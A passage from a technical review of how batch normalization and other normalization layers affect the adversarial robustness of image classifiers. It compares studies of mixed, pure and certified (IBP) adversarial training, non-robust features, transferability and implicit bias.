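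Another reason for caution is that Rebuffi and colleagues found that networks with shared group or layer normalization also lost nearly all their robustness in mixed training, even though they have no batch statistics to mix. An NF-ResNet also shares every parameter between clean and adversarial images, yet NoFrost kept 9.36% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit twice as large as theirs. Removing activation statistics altogether may have an effect that computing them separately for each image doesn't. The difference could also come from the training attack, which had only two steps in Rebuffi and colleagues' work, or from the attacks used for testing. Running the complete AutoAttack and a PGD attack of several hundred steps on the released NoFrost models would narrow down the possibilities.

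### Instance normalization and decision boundaries

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing BN with instance normalization (IN), under which clean and adversarial images never share a mean or variance. If sharing them were the whole problem, this replacement should have worked about as well as NoFrost, but it didn't. Wang and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that "Replacing BN with IN doesn't work", although the results in their paper are less one-sided.

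They treat this as an argument for removing normalization altogether. It is also evidence against their explanation of why removal helps, because instance normalization avoids mixing statistics but failed to deliver the same benefit. The evidence is weak, though, because instance normalization is poorly suited to image classification. It gives every channel the same average in every image, which erases information about how strongly each feature appears. Group normalization would have been a fairer test, since it came much closer to BN in Wu and He's ImageNet experiments.

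To explain NoFrost's advantage, Wang and colleagues measured three properties of the trained networks:

- The *margin* is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted label changes.
- *Boundary thickness* is the distance over which the network's confidence passes from one class to another. A thin boundary means that a tiny step can turn a confident prediction into a different confident prediction.
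- *Smoothness* describes how little the output changes when the input changes slightly.

NoFrost did better than BN on all three. The margin result adds little to the accuracies, because robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of images the network classifies correctly with a margin larger than ε. Finding the nearest boundary also requires a search, and a weak search overestimates the margin just as a weak attack overestimates robustness. The smoothness result is more informative. Gradient masking often goes with a jagged loss surface, so NoFrost's smoothness is some evidence that its robustness is not just masking, though it can't replace testing with an attack that works without gradients.

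### What changed along with BN

NoFrost differs from the ResNet-50 with BN in several ways besides lacking BN. It has standardized weights, fixed scaling factors in every block and a learned multiplier on each branch. NF-ResNets also apply the activation function before each convolution instead of after it (pre-activation), and the standard recipe adds dropout and stochastic depth. Any of these might improve accuracy or robustness by itself.

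Weight standardization is the most plausible rival explanation. Before the learned and fixed gains are applied, a standardized filter's weight vector has length 1, so the filter's output can't change by more than its input does. BN imposes no such limit, and it amplifies attacks on inputs that vary little across the training images. A standardized filter leaves such attacks small, unless the network learns a large gain to compensate. This difference would make NoFrost more robust even if it were trained only on adversarial images rather than on a mix of clean and adversarial ones.

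Exploding gradients at initialization are a much less likely explanation. The square of the fixed gain of 1.71 is 2.93, the same factor by which BN enlarges squared changes after a ReLU. In a plain stack of layers, gradients would therefore grow just as fast with standardized weights as with BN. Residual networks of both kinds avoid this growth by keeping the branches small.

The cleanest control would add BN back to the NF-ResNet without changing anything else, including the standardized weights, the scaling factors and the regularization. Brock, De and Smith had already shown that a normalizer-free network can train with one BN layer, which they added after the first convolution to stabilize training on heavily altered images. If adding BN throughout lowered NoFrost's accuracy to that of the ordinary ResNet-50, BN would be responsible for the difference, whereas little change would mean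 the rest of the design was responsible.

That control would show whether BN causes the damage but not how. Training the same pair of networks on adversarial images alone would help show how. If the two-domain hypothesis is right, NoFrost's advantage in robustness should largely disappear, since BN would no longer have to normalize two kinds of training image. If the advantage remained, the limit on each filter's sensitivity, or some other effect of removing BN, would explain it better than the mixing of statistics.

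## The case that batch normalization helps adversarial training

Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, argued that BN helps when every training image is adversarial. They studied pure adversarial training with PGD and a method that trains networks to be provably robust. Both are unstable, and at worst the network gives every image the same label. They attributed the instability to a rough loss surface and constant shifts in the inputs to the deeper layers, and found that BN reduced both.

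### A rough loss surface and drifting inputs

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation, and a slight change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. For a unit with a single weight w, an attack of size ε can add at most ε|w| to the output. The slope of ε|w| jumps from −ε to +ε as w passes through zero, so a larger ε makes a larger jump. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that the gradients of whole networks can jump too, and that larger perturbation limits lead to sharper minima.

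Sridhar and colleagues took three measurements at every tenth training batch:

- The *gradient norm* is the size of the gradients, averaged over the network. Large gradients cause large changes to the weights.
- The *largest eigenvalue of the Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 diverges in any direction where the curvature stays above 20.
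- *Feature drift* is the movement from batch to batch of the mean and variance of the deepest feature map, averaged over its channels.

With BN, the gradient norm and the largest eigenvalue were far lower and stabilized during training. The mean and variance of the deepest features also fluctuated less. Ioffe and Szegedy originally justified BN as a way to reduce this kind of drift, which they called internal covariate shift. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) later found that the drift mattered little in ordinary training and attributed BN's benefits to its smoothing of the loss surface instead. Sridhar and colleagues concluded that both the reduced drift and the smoothing matter in adversarial training.

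These measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Because BN cancels the scale of the weights before it, doubling those weights halves their gradient and quarters the curvature without changing the network's output. The main network had no weight decay to keep its weights small, so larger weights could account for part of the improvement. As for the drift curves, Sridhar and colleagues divided each one by its own standard deviation, which gives them all the same variance. A smoother curve therefore shows that more of the variation came from slow trends, not that the curve varied less overall.

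### Accuracy when every training image is adversarial

The accuracy results don't depend on those measurements. Sridhar and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters, with and without BN before each ReLU. On CIFAR-10, they trained against ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit 10% higher than in testing, and tested with all four attacks in AutoAttack. Each cell gives accuracy without BN, then with it.

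| Test limit | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 65.1% → 75.5% | 39.2% → 43.2% | 34.5% → 39.4% |
| 10/255 | 55.8% → 69.1% | 34.2% → 39.2% | 28.5% → 33.6% |
| 16/255 | 38.9% → 54.2% | 23.9% → 28.9% | 16.9% → 22.5% |

BN improved every figure. The gains under PGD also appeared under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain them. As the limit grew, the gain in clean accuracy rose from 10 points to 15. The gain under AutoAttack rose only from 4.9 points to 5.6, but the 5.6 points were a much larger share of the remaining accuracy.

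The gain in robustness seems to come entirely from higher accuracy on clean images. Of the clean images each network classified correctly, the network without BN still classified 53% correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the network with BN 52%. At 16/255, the shares were 43% and 41%. BN helped the network learn to classify more images correctly, but a correctly classified image was no harder to attack. This fits with BN making ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable, since a layer can make training easier without making the network less sensitive to perturbations.

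On MNIST, with a training limit of 0.4, the network without BN failed to train at all. The network with BN kept 94.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at a test limit of 0.3, the second-best result on the public leaderboard at the time. At smaller limits both networks trained well, and BN added about half a point or less.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarially training only the BN layers can make an ordinarily trained network much more robust. They froze the rest of a 20-layer ResNet and trained its BN layers, which held 0.15% of the parameters, on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for full adversarial training. Updating only the normalization statistics gave almost no robustness, and training only the affine parameters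 gave 14.7% robust accuracy with very poor clean accuracy. On average, the fine-tuned layers had a lower γ/σ, which suggests that they switched off some channels that attacks could exploit.

Xie and Yuille had found 0% robust accuracy in a similar experiment on ImageNet, but with twice the perturbation limit. Walter and colleagues show that BN layers can make ordinary filters partly robust, at least on small images. They didn't compare this with adjusting the same number of parameters in a network without BN, so BN may not be necessary for the effect.

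### Training for guaranteed robustness

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove that a network's prediction is robust, which an attack cannot do. It starts with the box of all images within ε of the original and computes a lower and an upper bound for every activation, layer by layer. In a linear layer with weights W, the center of the box passes through as usual and its radius r becomes |W|r. ReLU then acts on each bound separately. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of training, gives a small example. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU turns that range into 0 to 2, so the output 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) cannot be negative. In a classifier, if the lower bound on the true class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation within ε can change the label. The share of test images that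 pass this check is the verified accuracy. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. IBP training minimizes a weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss at the worst scores that the bounds allow.

A BN layer in such a network has to normalize the lower and upper bounds as well as the clean activations. Sridhar and colleagues computed the mean and variance from the clean batch alone, applied them to all three, and used only these to update the running statistics. Suppose a channel has a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with γ = 1 and β = 0. An activation of 1.2 with bounds of 0.8 and 1.6 becomes 0.4 with bounds of −0.4 and 1.2. The interval doubles in width because BN multiplies it by |γ|/σ. *SHIELD* (2025), a defense for networks that learn incrementally, instead computes the statistics over the lower and upper bounds together, so wide intervals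 raise the variance, which makes BN shrink them.

With the clean-batch rule, BN raised verified accuracy from 91.25% to 93.38% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, from 25.3% to 27.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 19.7% to 24.4% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. On MNIST, the network with BN also beat CROWN-IBP by 0.4 points, although CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds and took more than four times as long to train. But Sridhar and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP only without BN, so the result doesn't show that plain IBP is better.

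In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested BN in IBP training more carefully, with five runs per setting. The table gives the verified accuracy of a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training began with a warmup that raised ε to its full value over 20 epochs in the short schedule and 80 in the long one.

| BN layers | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
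|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 30.6% |
| After convolutions only | 28.9% | 30.8% |
| After every hidden layer | 30.1% | 33.0% |

BN after every hidden layer added 2.4 points in the long schedule but only 0.3 in the short one, where ε rose more quickly. If BN helped mainly by preventing instability, it should have helped more in the short schedule. Leaving out the BN layer after the fully connected layer, as earlier networks had done, removed nearly all the benefit.

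Shi and colleagues' explanation is specific to IBP. A ReLU unit whose input has an upper bound below zero always outputs zero, so its output interval has no width. IBP training therefore tends to switch units off, which tightens the bounds but wastes the network's capacity. BN keeps more units active by centering each channel's activations near zero. This could explain why BN improves verified accuracy, but not why it helps PGD training, which has no bounds to tighten by switching units off.

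Recent benchmarks use BN by default. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods of certified training rely on IBP. Mao and colleagues built BN into their standard network, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also places it before every activation function. Neither benchmark's main comparison includes a network without BN, so these comparisons show that researchers have adopted BN but don't measure how much it now contributes.

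They do show how much other choices matter. Mao and colleagues found that earlier programs often handled BN incorrectly. For example, some split batches that were too large for memory and normalized each part with its own statistics. With corrected BN and the published settings, plain IBP reached 93.18% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with 93.10% in the literature. Better tuning raised this to 93.80%, and Kaulen and colleagues' automated search reached 94.00%. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of the BN corrections and the tuning can't be fully separated. The gain from tuning is less than half of the two points that Sridhar and colleagues attributed to BN, but a poorly tuned baseline could still have inflated their result.

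### A study that found no benefit

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that BN did not change robust accuracy in pure adversarial training. They considered this reasonable because adversarial training already discards non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. BN therefore can't make the network rely on them more.

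Both teams tested an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, but under very different conditions.

| | Sridhar and colleagues | Benz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in training | 16/255 per pixel value | Euclidean length of 0.5 |
| Limit in testing | 16/255 per pixel value | Euclidean length of 0.25 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Training length | 80 epochs | 150 epochs |
| Strongest attack in this comparison | AutoAttack | PGD, 10 steps, 1,000 images |
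| Effect of BN on robust accuracy | 21.3% → 24.3% | none |

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 3.5, which is 14 times Benz and colleagues' test limit. Their lower learning rate and longer training would also have helped a network without BN perform closer to one with it. The two results are compatible if BN helps mainly when adversarial training is difficult. But in Sridhar and colleagues' main network, BN's benefit under AutoAttack was only slightly smaller at 8/255 than at 16/255, so it does not clearly approach zero at smaller limits.

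Benz and colleagues could also have missed a small benefit. They showed their result only as curves over the course of training, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points in either direction. BN added 2.9 points in Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet. Repeating the experiment at 8/255 with AutoAttack and the full test set would be a much better test of whether the two teams really disagree.

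### Whether the networks without BN had a fair chance

Sridhar and colleagues made their unnormalized ResNet by deleting the BN layers from the standard network. Without a substitute such as Fixup or SkipInit, the variance of the activations grows about 256-fold over the network's eight blocks. Some of BN's 2.9-point advantage under AutoAttack could therefore come from a poorly scaled baseline. Wang and colleagues used properly scaled networks, but they trained them on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

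Initialization is a less convincing explanation for the plain convolutional networks. Errors in the scale of the weights compound with depth, so removing BN should reduce a deeper network's accuracy more. Sridhar and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST at a test limit of 0.2. BN raised accuracy under PGD from 92.9% to 97.0% in a network with two convolutional layers, but by just half a point in one with five. The smaller network also had far fewer parameters, which may have made it more likely to get stuck.

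The failure at a training limit of 0.4 is weaker evidence for BN than it seems, because the same architecture trained successfully without BN under IBP, with the same data and limit. The IBP recipe began with ten epochs on clean images and raised ε gradually over the next 50, while the PGD recipe lists no such warmup. Raising ε gradually was already a known remedy for instability in PGD training, so BN may have fixed a problem that a gradual increase could have fixed more simply.

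IBP needs its own kind of initialization. Shi and colleagues calculated that at the start of training, with the common Xavier initialization, a layer with n inputs widens the average interval by a factor of √n/4, which is about 45 for their largest layer. They derived starting weights that keep this factor at 1, but they didn't test these weights without BN in their main ablation. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether BN would still add 2.4 points to a well-initialized network. When they added the new weights to a network that already had full BN, verified accuracy changed by only +0.3 points in the short schedule and −0.6 in the long one.

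### Mixed training as the exception

Sridhar and colleagues' case for BN doesn't extend to mixed training, in which they weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally. They trained the same ResNet at 16/255 by three methods, with and without BN.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial | 55.8% → 66.4% | 21.3% → 24.3% |
| TRADES | 67.3% → 70.4% | 17.3% → 17.2% |
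| Mixed | 81.1% → 51.3% | 16.5% → 12.5% |

In mixed training, BN lowered clean accuracy by 30 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by four. Sridhar and colleagues took this as confirmation of the two-domain hypothesis. However, switching from pure adversarial to mixed training lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 4.9 points even without BN, when clean and adversarial examples shared no batch statistics. With BN, the drop was 11.8 points. Competition between the clean and adversarial losses could explain the 4.9-point drop, and BN evidently made the drop larger.

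The fall in clean accuracy is harder to explain. The network with BN classified clean images less accurately after mixed training than after training without clean images. By contrast, Xie and Yuille's shared-BN network had lost robustness but kept its clean accuracy. The network may have learned to classify clean images using each batch's statistics, and so performed worse on them with the running statistics used at test time. Testing the network in training mode would have shown whether this was the cause.

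IBP training also combines a clean loss with a robust one, yet BN helped there. Sridhar and colleagues attributed the difference to IBP training taking all its BN statistics from the clean batch, both during training and for use at test time. They suggested a similar rule for TRADES and mixed training, using the statistics of one batch, either clean or adversarial, for both, but left the experiment to future work.

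## Is the batch at fault, or normalization of any kind?

Benz and colleagues found in 2021 that layer, group and instance normalization, like BN, make ordinarily trained networks easier to attack. This conflicts with explanations of BN's harm that depend on the batch. Galloway and colleagues blamed the information BN loses when it standardizes activations across a batch. Awais and colleagues blamed the running statistics, which BN collects from clean images and then applies to adversarial ones, as if both came from the same distribution. The other three methods treat each image separately and have no running statistics, so on either account they should leave robustness intact. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2024) nonetheless suggests considering layer or instance normalization as alternatives to BN.

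### Four normalization layers compared

The table compares networks trained with each kind of normalization and with none. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The attack could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Data and network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6%, 28.0% | 76.5%, 19.5% | 68.0%, 13.7% | 71.1%, 17.4% | 74.7%, 20.3% |
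| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90.1%, 51.3% | 92.5%, 39.3% | 88.4%, 31.4% | 90.5%, 42.4% | 90.7%, 39.4% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95.8%, 62.2% | 96.4%, 52.9% | 96.6%, 47.4% | 96.2%, 59.6% | 96.2%, 59.5% |

In all seven combinations of network and dataset tested, every kind of normalization lowered robust accuracy. The average loss was 11.7 points with BN, 9.6 with layer normalization, 10.1 with group normalization and 17.5 with instance normalization. The last three do not depend on the batch, so normalization can clearly make a network more vulnerable without batch dependence.

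The batch may still add to the harm in some networks. Layer normalization reduced robustness less than BN did in five of the seven cases, and for VGG16 on SVHN it lowered robustness by 2.7 points, compared with 9.3 for BN. But it reduced robustness more than BN did in both 50-layer ResNets.

The averages also fit an explanation based on scale. Batch and instance normalization rescale each channel separately, so they amplify a channel that barely varies until its variation matches that of the others. Layer normalization divides all channels by one standard deviation, which leaves a weak channel weak compared with its neighbors, and group normalization falls in between. The two methods that rescale each channel separately had the highest average losses. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because the loss with layer normalization was still nearly ten points.

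On ImageNet the attack was extremely weak. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.25, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, changes each value by about a sixth of one step on the 0–255 scale. When Benz and colleagues allowed a full step per value, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 2.2% without normalization and 0.5% with BN, so removing normalization helps these networks withstand only slightly stronger attacks.

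The measured gap in robustness between no normalization and BN also depends on the attack's loss function. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gap was 20 points under PGD with cross-entropy loss but 8 points with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The cross-entropy attack had overestimated the unnormalized network's robustness at 29.2%, when it was at most 17.1%. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss widened the gap from 5 points to 10. The comparison of all four normalizers used only cross-entropy, so the size of each drop in robustness is uncertain, even if the direction is consistent.

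### Features that a small change can reverse

Benz and colleagues conjectured that normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features, a concept from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

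- f is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- f is *robust* if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still at least some γ > 0 when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image.
- f is *useful but non-robust* if it is useful on clean images but the attacker can push that second average below zero.

For example, suppose an input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second input has the same distribution at one-tenth the scale. Scaled to variance 1, both correlate with the label equally well, with an average y · f(x) of about 0.71. If an attacker can move each input by 0.2, the first average falls to 0.57 and the second to −0.71. The second input is a non-robust feature, and training only for clean accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using it.

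To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features predicted the label. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images, compared with 10% for guessing. They also built the opposite kind of set by synthesizing images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

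This account of adversarial examples is incomplete, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged other possible causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Robust and non-robust features may not be cleanly separate either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

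Benz and colleagues found some support for their conjecture in tests on corrupted images. Networks without normalization did better than normalized ones on images with random noise, but worse on images with fog or changed contrast. Adversarial training, which removes non-robust features, also helps with noise and hurts with fog and contrast. The researchers inferred that noise mainly destroys non-robust features.

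The contrast result has a simpler explanation for some layers. Instance normalization, which did especially well on contrast, divides each channel by its standard deviation within that image. This cancels most of a change in contrast, whatever features the network has learned.

### Gradient similarity as a measure of robustness

Robust accuracy depends on how many useful features a network has learned as well as on how robust they are. To measure robustness separately, Benz and colleagues added slight random noise ν to each image and compared the gradient of the loss before and after:

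similarity = ∇L(x) · ∇L(x + ν) / ( ‖∇L(x)‖ · ‖∇L(x + ν)‖ )

A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, so the loss is close to linear around the image. A value near 0 means the noise has completely changed the gradient's direction. In adversarially trained networks, the average similarity stayed close to 1. In ordinarily trained networks, it fell during training and was lower with any of the four kinds of normalization than with none. Penalizing low similarity during training raised robust accuracy considerably and hardly changed clean accuracy.

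However, high similarity does not guarantee robustness. A two-class linear classifier always scores 1 because its gradient points the same way everywhere, but it can still be very easy to attack, since many tiny changes add up across the pixels. The measure depends only on the gradient's direction and not on its size, which determines how much damage a small step does.

Low similarity can even make a network look more robust. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method with a limit of 4/255, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 kept 51.3% accuracy with BN and 23.3% without, the reverse of the ranking under PGD. Benz and colleagues explain that a one-step attack relies on a nearly linear loss, which networks with BN don't have. PGD can correct its direction at every step. If 20 steps were too few to follow the more curved loss, PGD would have overestimated the robustness of the normalized networks, and the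 real difference would be larger than in the table.

### Training on one kind of feature at a time

The most direct evidence about features comes from training an 18-layer ResNet, with and without BN, on datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues. Both versions learned from images with mainly robust features. On images with only non-robust features, the network without BN never exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The network with BN stayed at 10% for about 25 epochs and then began to learn. Its gradient similarity rose during those epochs and dropped sharply once learning started. The delay recurred in repeated runs.

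Benz and colleagues then built a training set in which the two kinds of feature indicate different classes. For example, an image that looks like a deer might carry a perturbation toward "cat" and be labeled "cat". A network can fit this set by using the visible shapes, which teaches it to classify deer as cats, or by using the perturbations, which teaches it the non-robust features of real cats. Ordinary test images show which features it used, because a network that used the shapes classifies a deer as a cat, while one that used the perturbations classifies it as a deer.

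With BN, the network relied on the robust features at first. Its predictions matched them on about 80% of test images within a few epochs, but this agreement then dropped sharply as the network came to rely on the non-robust features. Without BN, it used the robust features throughout. Benz and colleagues concluded that BN is crucial for learning non-robust features.

That conclusion is too strong for networks trained on ordinary images. If networks without BN learned only robust features, they would resist small attacks, but the unnormalized ResNet-50 on ImageNet lost nearly all its accuracy when an attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Either it had learned many non-robust features, or most of its vulnerability came from something else.

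Another problem is that Benz and colleagues extracted all the features in their datasets from one ResNet-50, an architecture that normally includes BN. An unnormalized network might fail to learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features but still learn others. One could test this by extracting a second dataset from an unnormalized network and training both kinds of network on it.

The unnormalized network may also have been harder to train. Images whose labels contradict their visible content are difficult to fit, and both versions used the same learning rate, although networks without BN often need a different one. The network's failure to train with one training setup doesn't prove that it can't learn the features.

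### Transfer between networks

Adversarial images made on one network often fool others. On ImageNet, a basic iterative attack on a ResNet-50 without BN produced images that fooled five other architectures 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 69.1% for a ResNet-50 with BN. Benz and colleagues attribute the difference to robust features, which they believe transfer better between networks.

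Ilyas and colleagues had explained transfer the other way, by the non-robust features that different networks share. They found that attacks on a ResNet-50 transferred best to the architectures that learned most from its non-robust features. The two accounts aren't strictly contradictory, but better transfer can't simply be taken as a sign of robust features. A more nearly linear loss could also explain the result without reference to features, because an attack would then depend less on the peculiarities of one network.

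In a second transfer test, Benz and colleagues matched a network's activations instead of attacking its answers. For each target image, they started from an image of a different class and modified it to produce the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. They then checked how often other VGG16 networks assigned the result to the target image's class.

| Normalization in the source network | Recognized, ordinary training | Recognized, adversarial training |
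|---|---|---|
| None | 66–79% | 76–83% |
| Batch | 46–59% | 79–85% |
| Instance | 30–43% | 58–64% |
| Layer | 52–61% | 69–76% |
| Group | 46–63% | 63–66% |

After ordinary training, images from the unnormalized network were the easiest for other networks to recognize, as the conjecture predicts. Adversarial training removed BN's disadvantage, which is also consistent with the conjecture because such training leaves networks few non-robust features to rely on. But images from networks with instance and group normalization still transferred much worse than the rest, so something other than non-robust features must also affect these scores.

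### Comparing networks that fit equally well

Normalization usually improves clean accuracy, and a more accurate network may be less robust simply because it has learned more. The ResNet-50 without normalization was 4.9 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than the one with BN. Brock, De and Smith had already shown that carefully scaled networks without normalization can match those with BN, so the ResNet-50 without normalization may have been undertrained.

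Some of the results in Benz and colleagues' comparison do come from networks with similar clean accuracy:

- On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 71.1% with layer normalization and 71.6% without normalization, but its robust accuracy was 10.6 points lower.
- On CIFAR-10, VGG11 reached 90.5% with layer normalization and 90.1% without, and its robust accuracy was 8.9 points lower.
- Instance normalization lowered both clean and robust accuracy in all four VGG and ResNet pairs for which the table of results on CIFAR-10 VGGs and ImageNet ResNets allows a comparison.

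A trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness can't explain these cases. Faster training can't easily explain the low gradient similarity either, because skip connections also make networks easier to train but had little lasting effect on gradient similarity. In ResNets of 20 and 56 layers, BN and Fixup gave nearly the same clean accuracy, but similarity was lower with BN.

Two networks with equal test accuracy may not have fitted their training images equally closely. A network with layer normalization could reach a much lower training loss without classifying new images any better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that continued training can badly damage robustness, so the networks compared should also have equal training loss. Benz and colleagues did not report such a comparison, and no study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have reported one for adversarial robustness.

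In the closest recent work, *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) gave some training images wrong labels and measured how many of these labels a network learned. They compared checkpoints with and without BN in three ways, matching them by amount of training, test loss, or overall performance. In each comparison, the networks with BN had memorized more of the wrong labels. BN therefore changes what networks learn, even when they have made similar progress by these measures.

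They explain this with a calculation for a single channel. Suppose a mislabeled image's activation lies t standard deviations from the mean of a batch of B images, and the network already classifies the others well. If the image has little in common with the rest of the batch, one training step with BN moves it toward its wrong label faster than a step without BN, by a factor of about

(γ/σ)² · (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

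With B = 256, t = 5 and γ/σ = 2, the factor is about 3.2. The outlier shifts the batch's mean and variance, so the second term is below 1 and slightly dampens the effect. Unusual images increase γ, while typical ones mostly determine σ, so the ratio tends to grow as long as there are outliers left to fit.

Fitting isolated mislabeled images could bring the decision boundary closer to their neighbors and so reduce robustness. Doan and colleagues did not test this, but their method of matching checkpoints would work just as well with PGD or AutoAttack.

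Better unnormalized networks now exist for testing whether normalization of any kind reduces robustness, including transformers that use S-shaped functions in place of layer normalization. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* attributes most of its gain in accuracy to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. Attacking these networks alongside their normalized counterparts would remove the objection that the unnormalized network had trained badly. The S-shaped functions flatten for large inputs, where gradients vanish, so a fair test would need an attack that works without gradients.

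### What training favors with BN

There is a theoretical reason to expect BN to reduce robustness even when networks train equally well with and without it. Many classifiers can fit the same training set perfectly, and the training method determines which one gradient descent approaches. This tendency is called the method's *implicit bias*.

Without BN, a linear classifier approaches the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. This boundary is also the hardest to cross with a small Euclidean perturbation. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends this kind of result to a broad class of nonlinear networks. *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier with BN instead approaches a boundary at the same distance from every training example, if one exists.

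A small example shows the harm this can do. One class contains the points (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the other contains (−1, 0) and (−3, −1).

1. Without BN, the weights approach the direction (1, 0). The nearest points lie at distance 1 from the boundary and the others at distance 3.
2. With BN, the weights approach the direction (1, −2), which gives every point in the first class a score of 1 and every point in the second a score of −1. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √5, puts all four points at a distance of about 0.45.

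Both classifiers label all these points correctly, but an attack less than half as large as the one needed against the other causes errors in the classifier with BN. Equal distances require that classifier to put its larger weight on the second coordinate, which varies less.

Equal margins can also improve clean accuracy. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, every patch of an image contains strong noise and the same much fainter pattern, which gives the label. The classifier with BN finds the pattern and makes no errors on new images, while the one without BN still makes errors. Cao and colleagues describe this as amplifying weak, stable features over strong, unstable ones. They also note that other examples would favor the classifier without BN. They don't consider attacks, but a small perturbation could reverse such a faint pattern.

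The experiments in *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) link this bias to the vulnerability of networks with BN. However, the proofs in both papers cover only linear classifiers and simple linear networks. A network without BN is not necessarily robust either, since *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a bias of gradient descent itself that leads to non-robust networks.

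Cao and colleagues' theorem also relies on a standard deviation computed over the whole training set, so it doesn't apply to layer, group or instance normalization. An explanation based on learning speed might cover all four. Networks generally learn coarse patterns before fine ones. In a standard approximation, the error in each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλs) after s training steps, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how easily the network learns that component. By the time a component with λ = 1 has lost 99% of its error, one with λ = 0.01 has lost less than 5%.

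*Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (2024) reports that normalization reduces spectral bias, the tendency to learn coarse patterns before fine detail, in networks that map positions to values such as colors. Benz and colleagues associate non-robust features with fine detail, so normalization of any kind might simply let a classifier learn them sooner. In that case, an unnormalized network would lose much of its robustness advantage if trained long enough to fit the same detail.

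## Shared statistics or shared parameters?

In mixed adversarial training, dual BN restores most of the robustness that shared BN loses. It gives clean and adversarial images separate normalization statistics and separate affine parameters, γ and β, so either could explain the improvement. Xie and Yuille credited the statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2022 that separate affine parameters are enough without separate statistics. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in 2024, but also found that separate statistics alone are nearly enough when the perturbations are small.

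### How separate parameters can replace separate statistics

Suppose a BN layer uses one shared mean μ_mix and one shared standard deviation σ_mix, but has a separate scale and offset for adversarial images. Dual BN would turn an adversarial activation x into

γ · (x − μ_adv) / σ_adv + β

The layer with shared statistics computes

γ′ · (x − μ_mix) / σ_mix + β′

The two results are equal for every x if

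γ′ = γ · σ_mix / σ_adv

β′ = β + γ · (μ_mix − μ_adv) / σ_adv

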